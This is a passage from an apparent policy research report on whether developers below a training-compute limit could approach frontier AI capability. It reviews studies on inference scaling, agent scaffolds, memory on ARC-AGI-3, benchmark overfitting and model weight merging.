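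This is some of the most direct evidence that inference scaling could widen the gap on hard tasks, but it is limited. Each rate of improvement is based on only two scores, one at low effort and one at high. The ratio of two rates can also exaggerate the difference between them when the smaller rate is close to zero. If the smaller model gained one point and the larger gained five, the ratio would be five, but the gap would have grown by only four points.

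### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

A bend in a chart of many models doesn't prove that any one model would do worse with more tokens. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey of reasoning models, notes that wrong answers often come with longer chains of reasoning than right ones. Hard problems could explain that, since they tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers. To separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty, experimenters have to control the length themselves.

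Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tested two open models of 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-32B and s1-32B, at different reasoning lengths. They cut off the reasoning at a set length, and if a model stopped early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. On 60 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 28.2% with 500 tokens, 53.8% with 8,000, 55.8% with 12,000 and 54.9% with 16,000. On GPQA Diamond, it peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. The best length also depended on difficulty; on another set of mathematics problems, the easiest needed about 1,000 tokens and the hardest about 7,500.

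The levelling-off in accuracy is more convincing than the decline. Zhou and colleagues report a fall of 0.9 points on AIME, but with one answer to each of 60 problems, a score can change only in steps of about 1.7 points. Between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, they also count 61 changes from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, which should lower accuracy, yet they report a rise of about a point. Still, the survey cites several other studies in which accuracy rises with length, peaks and then declines.

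One cause may be that models reach a right answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in five open models that reason about diagrams and other images. They interrupted each model after every reasoning step and made it answer at once. Stopping at the first right answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten percentage points on average.

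Nobody could get that full benefit in practice, because knowing when to stop requires already knowing the answer. Some of the lost answers may also have been lucky guesses, since asking after every step gives a model many chances to guess. But lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, where the models lost a right answer only 11% of the time, compared with 24% on questions with free-form answers. Stopping earlier saved tokens but didn't prevent these losses. Caldarella and colleagues found the same problem in language-only models.

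Neither experiment included a frontier model, so they don't show whether this problem is worse for open models than for closed ones. But they suggest that an excluded developer with a mid-sized open model can't keep raising accuracy by lengthening the chain of thought. After roughly ten thousand tokens on problems like these, extra compute is probably better used for further attempts or for checking.

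### A small model that combines its own answers

In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a way to keep using compute after a single answer stops improving. They mainly tested it on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open four-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the rule of thumb, a developer could train a model of that size on about 42 trillion tokens without passing 10²⁴ FLOP.

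In the first round, the model writes 16 answers to a problem. In each later round, it writes 16 new ones, each after reading four random answers from the previous round and being told to combine them into a better one. After ten rounds, the experimenters submit one of the final 16 at random. No separate verifier checks the answers, so the method depends on the model's ability to tell good steps from bad ones when it compares attempts.

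The model's score rose from 43.9% to 73.2% on AIME 2025 and from 27.2% to 47.6% on HMMT, another mathematics competition. It rose less on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 49.6% to 56.7%. The smallest gain, from 41.9% to 47.4%, was on SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on factual knowledge.

Some of the improvement came from having 160 answers. A majority vote among 160 independent answers scored 68.3% on AIME, achieving most of the gain there, and 48.2% on SuperGPQA, slightly better than the new method. Repeatedly combining answers made a clearer difference on HMMT, where the majority vote scored only 35.0%.

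With this help, the small model roughly matched DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, and beat them on some tests. Both models were about eight months old when the paper appeared in September 2025 and were no longer at the frontier. OpenAI had released GPT-5 a month earlier. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, GPT-5 scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 with a single answer of about 13,000 tokens. The improved small model was still about 21 points behind GPT-5.

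Each problem takes a modest amount of compute. Answers were capped at 8,192 tokens, so 160 of them contain at most 1.3 million tokens, and the model reads up to another 4.7 million when it combines them. Processing all these tokens takes a model of this size at most about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. One H100-class chip, running at a tenth of the speed assumed earlier for training, would need about ten minutes.

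Over successive rounds, the share of right answers rose toward a ceiling, which was the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 answers was right. That ceiling hardly changed from round to round on the mathematics tests, and it fell by 6–8% on LiveCodeBench. The model was mostly spreading solutions it had already found, so a problem it never solved in the first round usually stayed unsolved. A larger pool of answers raises the ceiling but needs more rounds or larger groups to reach it.

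The method also helps stronger models. When Venkatraman and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, rose from 37.8% to 59.3%. That beat Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own high-compute reasoning system, at about a tenth of the cost. So a licensed project could use the same method, and the match with o3-mini disappears if o3-mini also gets 160 attempts.

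A simpler form of extra inference gives the model one chance to correct itself. *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) asked models to write short programs from mathematical descriptions and ran the programs on hidden test cases. With one attempt, gpt-oss-120b got 55.1% of the test cases right, compared with 56.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of four cheaper closed models in the study. If gpt-oss-120b's program failed any of the public examples, a second prompt showed it the errors and let it try again. This raised its score by about four points and put it ahead of Sonnet, which was given only one attempt.

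Dan also shows that a low token limit can make a reasoning model look worse than it is. With a limit of 1,600 tokens, 36% of gpt-oss-120b's responses contained no answer because the model had used all its tokens on hidden reasoning. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4-mini had the same problem.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro

DeepSeek-V3.2 can be compared with a frontier model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, about two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro came out. It trained the standard version to keep its reasoning short, to save users money and time, and loosened that restriction for a second version, called Speciale. The last column below shows how many tokens Speciale used for each token Gemini used.

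| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V3.2 | V3.2-Speciale | Gemini 3 Pro | Speciale's tokens ÷ Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.1% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 1.5 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 1.7 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 90.2% | 94.4% | 93.3% | 1.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.3% | 84.5% | 83.3% | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83.3% | 88.7% | 90.7% | 2.1 |
| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 2386 | 2701 | 2708 | 3.5 |
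| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.1% | 30.6% | 37.7% | 2.3 |

Speciale beat Gemini on all four mathematics tests, but the margins are tiny. AIME has only 30 problems, so a one-point lead is less than one problem. Speciale came close on programming but used two to three and a half times as many tokens. It trailed by six or seven points on the two tests that depend most on broad knowledge, despite using at least twice as many tokens. DeepSeek attributes Speciale's narrower knowledge to fewer training FLOP and plans to fix it with a larger initial training run. That fits the theory that extra reasoning can't supply facts the model never learned.

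*Position*, a 2026 paper by Goemans, Altman and colleagues from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites both this result and the Qwen3-4B experiment as evidence that inference compute can shrink the gap between frontier and weaker models. It says that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on a series of benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. That range applies to the four mathematics tests, and the claim would have been much weaker if it had included the other four tests.

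DeepSeek also trained Speciale differently from V3.2, so the two differ in more than their token allowance. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning used more than a tenth as much compute as its initial training, which an agreement with a tight post-training limit might prohibit. The table therefore shows what a developer can achieve by training a model to reason at length and then letting it use more tokens, rather than what an outsider could get from an existing model without further training.

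### Open models as judges of proofs

Many of these methods depend on recognising a right answer, so it matters whether an open model can check work as well as a frontier model can. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on olympiad-level proofs written by language models in ordinary mathematical prose and graded by human experts. It compared four open models with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about four and two months old at the time.

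The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A judge that guesses at random would score 50%. With ordinary prompts, scores ranged from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The open models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs, which they did 13.3 percentage points more often than the frontier models did. Sometimes the judge repeated a proof's mistaken argument and approved it, and other times it filled in a missing step itself and marked the proof correct.

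Naik and colleagues dealt with this by running the same model 12 times on each proof. Five runs used a general grading prompt, and the other seven each used a specialised one, such as to find the first unjustified step or to check whether the proof applies each theorem properly. The system accepted a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On one of the three sets of proofs, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, above both frontier models. Its verdicts also became more consistent, with the same one given three times in a row for 92.0% of proofs, up from 76.8%.

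The frontier models were run without the 12-call method, so this again compares an improved open model with an unimproved closed one. Closed models also helped to design the method. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, searched for the prompts, and GPT-5 Mini labelled the errors in the proofs used for the search. An outsider without access to such tools would have to do this work with open models or people. But anyone can copy the finished prompts, which also worked on the other open models, although Naik and colleagues tuned them only for gpt-oss-120b.

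A judge can match a frontier judge and still be too inaccurate for repeated sampling. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct proofs and 15% of flawed ones. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, about 59% of the accepted proofs are correct. If it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, only about 5% are. Even a judge with Gemini's average accuracy, making both kinds of error equally often, would raise that 5% to only about 7%. Better checking therefore helps an outsider most on problems that its model can already solve fairly often.

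### Token budgets in long agent tasks

Agents can use far more tokens than a model answering a single question. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most systematic test so far of what larger budgets achieve. The institute gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 30 million tokens per attempt, and summarised an agent's earlier work whenever its context window filled up. The models date from May 2025 to March 2026, so the newest was about three months old. The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from the largest in common use to the institute's limit.

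| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Test budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics, with tools) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
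| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the usual budgets were already large, but on HealthBench even a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result depends on only 12 problems.

Separate tests of ten models on 71 cybersecurity exercises went further, up to 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. An excluded developer could use that many tokens on important tasks. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K2, 50 million tokens take about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting the extra computation that long inputs require. Sixteen chips running at a tenth of the earlier training speed could do this in about 40 minutes, though one agent working step by step would take longer.

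It is less clear that the outsider's model would use the tokens well. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more reliably. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most newer ones. On a simulated 32-stage attack on a computer network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving at a low level, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which is seven months newer, levelled off only after completing most of the attack. On such tasks, giving everyone more tokens would widen the gap.

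When the researchers instead divided the same total budget among ten independent attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded, older models tended to gain more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. So an outsider could catch up a little by running many attempts, provided it could identify the successful one. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each was right, but only 9.3 points when it wasn't.

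These results apply less directly to training limits because the study compares old models with new ones, and newer models don't always have more training compute. Better training methods could explain much of the difference between them, and a developer below the limit might adopt those methods too.

Other experiments also find that the best way to spend a large budget depends on the model and the task. *Infrathon* (2026) tested agents on speeding up the software that trains and runs AI models. It compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs with the same total GPU-hours. The long run did better on all six tasks for OpenAI's Astra, but on only three of the six for Anthropic's Claude. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) cites a study of coding sessions of up to 100 million tokens. Agents in these sessions at first improved faster than independent attempts would have, but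 later fell behind. Several shorter sessions could then beat one long session with the same total budget. One reason is that a growing history of old work can degrade an agent's behaviour.

There is less evidence about open models on long tasks. *Infrathon* included three, from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families. On 15 of 25 tasks, the one that wrote the most visible tokens also scored best of the three, compared with about eight tasks expected by chance. This suggests that persistence helps but doesn't prove it, since the models differ in other ways. In *LightThinker++* (2026), which tests a method for managing an agent's memory, accuracy rose quickly up to about 32,000–48,000 tokens and then stayed flat up to 110,000. The paper attributes the ceiling to the model's reasoning ability.

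DeepSeek reports a larger gain on BrowseComp, which asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. More than a fifth of the test cases overflowed DeepSeek-V3.2's memory of 128,000 tokens. Clearing the record of earlier searches whenever the memory was nearly full let the agent continue and raised its score from 51.4% to 67.6%. GPT-5, then four months old, scored 54.9% in the same comparison, apparently without having its record cleared.

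On 50 new agent tasks that DeepSeek generated automatically, an experimental version of its open model V3.2 did worse with four attempts than any of three closed models did with one. It solved 12% of the tasks with one attempt and 26% with four. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the weakest of the closed models, went from 34% to 62%, and GPT-5 went from 62% to 82%. The extra attempts more than doubled the open model's score, but it gained fewer percentage points than any of the closed models.

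## Experiments that change the scaffold and tools around a fixed model

### How an agent works through a software task

Suppose a hotel's booking program charges some guests for one night too many, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The scaffold sends the model the bug report, instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a command that searches the program's files for the code that counts nights. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. The model then sends a possible fix, an edit that stops the code from counting the day of departure, followed by a command to run the program's tests. One test fails, and the error message shows that a one-night stay now costs nothing. The model corrects its edit and reruns the test. Before the agent finishes, the scaffold may prompt it to run every test and compare its changes with the bug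 report.

The search gives the model information it lacked, because it had probably never seen this program. The test gives it feedback by showing that its first guess was wrong. A plan or an instruction to reread the edit provides neither. These steps can still help by making the model spend more compute or work in a sensible order, but a model that already does this may gain nothing from them.

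The scaffold also determines what the model can remember. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this with short artificial tasks in which the model needs a fact that appeared much earlier. OpenAI's low-cost gpt-6-luna succeeded every time when it could see the full message history. When the scaffold dropped the oldest messages, the model still succeeded in all 200 tasks where it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 where it couldn't, about as often as by guessing. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast.

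If the same pattern holds outside these artificial tasks, memory in the scaffold should matter much more to an agent learning the rules of an unfamiliar game than to one fixing software. The software agent can usually reopen a file it has forgotten, but the game agent may have worked out something that the screen will never show again.

### Converting a gain into training compute

The compute-equivalent gain comes from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods for improving finished models. The researchers measure the score of a model trained with compute C, then add the method and measure the new score. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is their estimate of the training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the new score without the method.

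The survey covers five types of method:

- tools, such as a calculator or web browser
- prompting, such as asking the model to reason step by step
- scaffolding, which includes agents
- choosing among several candidate answers
- producing better data for fine-tuning

In one experiment, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem, and a fine-tuned copy of the same model picked the one it rated most likely to be right. This beat a version with 175 billion parameters that answered without a verifier. OpenAI had trained both versions on the same number of tokens, so training the larger one had taken about 26 times as much compute. Sampling and verification therefore improved results at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning the verifier took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but each answer then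 took about 200 times as much inference compute.

Toolformer, a model of about 6 billion parameters, learned to use five tools, including a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and a translator. It beat the largest GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train. Toolformer showed no significant improvement on translation, despite having the translator. The two models come from different families, so differences in their training data may account for part of the result.

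Most of the methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and several had a gain above 20. Any fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. That figure excludes human labour and inference. Some methods did not increase the compute needed for an answer, while others multiplied it by 100 or more.

Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments. The researchers who produced those results had reasons to choose benchmarks that suited their methods. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning using newer models, it was smaller.

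The measure works especially badly for agents. A model without a scaffold can't run code or browse the web, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a bare model can attempt, GPT-3.5 in an agent scaffold called LATS beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt. That implies a gain of more than 10, for about 80 times the inference compute. On another test, Davidson and colleagues put the gain from LATS at about 400, but they extrapolated that figure from a 15-point difference between two models to a 39-point improvement, and they call it very uncertain.

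Much of the survey is also out of date. In 2023, developers added step-by-step reasoning and tool use to models that had not learned them well, but they now train models to do both. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark of that name, traces step-by-step reasoning from a technique for prompting GPT-3 to a built-in feature of OpenAI's o1. An excluded developer who starts from a 2026 open model already has most of these gains and can't count them again. Recent tests that change only the scaffold are a better guide to the gains that remain.

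### Scaffolds for software agents

On software tasks, good scaffolds now seem to differ less than they once did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with a low-effort scaffold and 62.2% with a high-effort one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives scores from 73.2% to 77.6% for the more recent Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in three different scaffolds. Because the models also differ, the scaffolds alone may account for less than that 4.4-point range. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 inside one scaffold raised the score by 24 points.

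*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, tests whether two elaborate commercial scaffolds outperform METR's simple ones. The commercial scaffolds are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which each company had optimised for its own models. METR's ReAct scaffold is a plain loop in which the model acts and reads the result. In its Triframe scaffold, copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the agent carries out the best. METR compares the scaffolds by the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time.

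Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with both running Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with both running GPT-5. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. METR notes that a person usually checks on these products, but nobody did in its tests.

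Other comparisons show bigger differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified. The largest difference it reports, nearly 48 points for a single model, comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which publishes results for the same models in different scaffolds. A gap that wide probably means one scaffold hardly worked with that model. Claude Code can look much better than one scaffold and no better than another, so a developer whose scaffold is already good should expect a smaller gain than these figures suggest.

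The most relevant test for an excluded developer uses only open models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling on 642 software tasks in three scaffolds. One provided a single command-line tool and stopped any command after 30 seconds. The other two added tools for reading, searching and editing files and had no time limit. The choice of scaffold mainly affected the number of tokens used per solved task. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million in one of the scaffolds with more tools and 2.6 million in the simplest, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three. Halving the tokens needed for each solution is useful to a developer with few chips, who could use the saved compute for further attempts.

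In small tests, chance can also make a scaffold seem to affect scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on 15 simulated customer-service tasks and found that changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 27 percentage points. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3% on one run and 86.7% on a second run with the same scaffold. A developer who tested a new scaffold only once could easily mistake a chance gain of this size for progress.

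### Memory and ARC-AGI-3

The biggest recent gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an agent has to discover the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person to finish a level gets a quarter of the credit, and later levels count for more. A change that saves many actions can therefore raise the score sharply.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests models in two setups. The standard setup gives every model the same simple interface. It carries forward the moves and the model's visible notes but discards its private reasoning after each action, and it drops the oldest messages when the record gets too long. The adapted setup uses each company's own features to preserve the reasoning and summarise the older history. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model in both:

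| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did far better in the adapted setup with reasoning switched off than in the standard setup with maximum reasoning. The adapted setup was cheaper at every level of effort, so extra inference compute can't explain the gain. In the standard setup, Astra apparently spent much of its effort working out again what it had already learned.

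The later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup in ARC Prize's November 2026 results. It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an older model. Preserving the reasoning and summarising the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth as many output tokens.

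OpenAI changed both settings together, so Lencevicius tried to separate their effects by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games, where the standard setup scored 63 points below the adapted one. Summarising old messages and inviting the model to keep notes closed 86% of the gap, even without access to its earlier reasoning. Summarising without that invitation closed only 43%. These figures are rough because each setup had one run per game, but they suggest that an outsider could get much of the benefit from summaries and notes, which any developer can add to an open model.

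Comparisons between models can also mix the two setups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 99.9% score OpenAI publicised for GPT-6 Astra depended on the adapted setup. The 7.8% score for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the standard one. The gap between them falls from 92 points to 55 when both models use the standard setup. The new model was therefore a large advance, but the headline figures exaggerated it.

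### Whether weaker models gain as much

Davidson and colleagues noted in 2023 that larger models often gained more from these methods. For example, step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

Starace tested whether that still holds, with three scaffolds and five closed models on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was a plain ReAct loop. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, using the same model for all three. On the harder questions, the gain from the divided scaffold depended more on the model's developer than on its general strength. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 56% to 84%, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 22 points and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 19. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 6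 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 only 2, both small enough to be chance.

Three details weaken this result. ReAct had different tools, so some of the gain may come from the tools. The 28-point gain for Opus excludes attempts that failed because of a software error in Anthropic's interface, and counting those attempts as wrong halves the gain. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the planner may have replaced reasoning that the models would normally do themselves.

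A third scaffold, in which the model wrote a full plan and then carried it out, worked poorly for Haiku, the weakest model. Haiku scored 22.6% with it on the easier questions, about 23 points below its best result. The planner-actor-rater scaffold had the same tools, so the tools don't explain the drop. Haiku may have made poor plans and then followed them.

Weaker models may benefit more from a scaffold designed by a person than from one they have to improve themselves. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two closed models of very different strength on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They compared the model developers' own coding products with VISTA, a scaffold built for visual games, and then let the models change VISTA as they played.

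| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own product (Claude Code or Codex) | 44.3 | 4.6 | 39.7 |
| VISTA, fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 | 22.2 |
| VISTA, model can update its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| VISTA, model can also write tools and instructions | 77.5 | 38.2 | 39.3 |

The fixed scaffold cut the gap almost in half because it helped only the weaker model. Once the models could improve the scaffold, Opus gained twice as many points as Terra and the gap returned to its original size, though proportionally both gained around 80%. Neither model is open, and the comparison in the first row is uneven because each model used a different product. Still, the results suggest that an outsider with skilled engineers could catch up somewhat on such tasks, until the project's stronger model began to design better scaffolds for itself.

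Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, ran open and closed models in the same scaffold. The model under test acts as a manager. It has to split a task, create helper agents, choose a model for each from a shared pool, and combine their results. It can't use tools or do the work itself. Since every manager draws on the same helpers, differences in the scores come mainly from how well it manages them. The benchmark has 400 tasks of eight kinds, three of which appear here beside the average for all eight:

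| Manager | Open weights? | Average | Advanced mathematics | Finding the cause of a system failure | Broad web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | no | 50.5 | 83.0 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 43.5 | 60.0 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | yes | 40.6 | 64.0 | 7.1 | 35.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 40.4 | 56.0 | 5.0 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | yes | 40.3 | 61.0 | 4.0 | 29.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | yes | 32.8 | 57.1 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
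| Qwen3-30B-A3B | yes | 25.2 | 69.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 |

Three of the large open models came within about three points of Claude Sonnet 4.6 but were ten points behind GPT-5.4. The smallest open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. By the rule of thumb, a developer could train a model of that size on some 55 trillion tokens without passing 10²⁴ FLOP. It did well at mathematics but badly at most tasks that depended on delegating work or combining results. Its average score was barely higher than the 24.4 that GPT-5-mini scored working alone, without a manager. It also often cost more to run than Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, because weak managers tended to repeat work and call their helpers more often.

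This is discouraging for a developer training below the lowest proposed ban threshold. A small model can follow a simple loop but may struggle to direct a complex scaffold. The developer could avoid some of this difficulty by deciding in advance how to divide the work, as long as the tasks are similar enough for one plan to suit them all.

On some benchmarks, changing the scaffold can change which model comes first. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared rankings of the same models in different scaffolds. The agreement score was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, though the second estimate is very uncertain. A study of frontier models cited in *Mingbird* (2026) also found reversed rankings. An outsider might therefore beat the frontier model on a particular benchmark by finding a scaffold that suits its own model while the project uses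 one that doesn't suit the frontier model, but this lead would disappear once the project tried other scaffolds.

### Scaffolds tuned on the test

A developer usually improves a scaffold by running it on some tasks, studying the failures and keeping the changes that raise the score. If the final score comes from the same tasks, lucky runs inflate it, and so do fixes that work only on those tasks, such as a hint about one game or a setting that one test needs. Those fixes won't help a user with a new problem.

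ARC Prize demonstrated this when it hired researchers to build general scaffolds using three of its public games, then tested the scaffolds on other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the scaffold and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. To illustrate the danger, ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's official leaderboard uses only private games. VISTA's reported perfect score on all the public games, with Claude Opus 5, therefore can't show how well it would handle new ones.

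Automatic scaffold design, in which a model reads the records of earlier attempts and rewrites the prompts, tools and memory around the agent, has the same problem. Wang and colleagues tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. When the models had no tests to guide them, the redesigned scaffold solved an average of 67.4% of tasks, slightly fewer than the original's 68.2%. Making five attempts in the original scaffold and letting the model choose the best gave 72.3%. When tests were available, the redesigned scaffolds solved 79.0% of tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 82.0% for five attempts in the original scaffold.

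Wang and colleagues then redesigned the scaffold using 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the best version using ten more, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2%, the same as with the original scaffold. GPT-5.4 mini, the weakest model, lost 1.4 points, but that is a difference of one run out of 68. They suggest that Terminal-Bench leaves little room for improvement because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. The gains in the ARC-AGI-3 games were larger because those games give continual feedback and models benefit from tools made for the particular game. The models adapted to each game separately, so that experiment doesn't show that a scaffold developed on one game would help on another.

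An excluded developer can avoid overestimating the gains from a new scaffold by testing it on held-out tasks and comparing it with extra attempts in the old scaffold at equal cost. A regulator would need the same two checks to judge how close excluded developers had come to the frontier.

### What happens when a scaffold becomes public

A scaffold is ordinary software and text, so a useful one spreads quickly. In a competition for open models on ARC-AGI-3, the small company Tufa Labs won an early prize by having a small model write and run Python code as it played. Tufa Labs published the scaffold, and according to Lencevicius, all three winners of the next prize built on it.

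The licensed project could copy the scaffold just as easily, and could also train its next model to work that way without it. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from outside teams will end up inside frontier models, as step-by-step reasoning did. The project could also keep its own scaffolds secret. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that the scores companies report with their own scaffolds are typically two to four points above the best open-source results, though some of that gap comes from using more compute.

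Outsiders who run an open model have one advantage over the project's customers: they see all of the model's reasoning and can store or summarise it freely. A company that sells access to a closed model can hide the reasoning and decide how much of it to preserve between requests. Outsiders have no such advantage over the project itself, which has the same control over its own model. But the best models already score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so on that test a better public scaffold can now help only lower-scoring models.

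## Experiments that merge the weights of open models

An excluded developer can also merge the parameters of several open models without a training run. Hobbyists and small companies do this routinely. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that merged models make up roughly 30% of the Open LLM leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and that users can build them on consumer hardware.

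### How merging works

To merge models, an engineer combines the specialists' differences from their shared base and adds the result back to it. Suppose one parameter is 0.50 in the base, 0.58 in a mathematics specialist and 0.46 in a Japanese specialist, so the differences are +0.08 and −0.04. The common methods vary in how they treat them:

- Plain averaging gives each of k specialists a weight of 1/k, so the merged parameter is 0.52.
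- Task arithmetic lets the engineer choose the weights. With a weight of 1 for both specialists, the result is 0.54.
- TIES discards the smallest changes, works out whether the overall change to each parameter is up or down, and averages only the changes in that direction. Here it keeps the +0.08 and gives 0.58.
- DARE sets a random share p of the changes to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p to compensate. If p is 50%, the mathematics specialist's change becomes either zero or +0.16. The engineer then combines what remains by task arithmetic or TIES.

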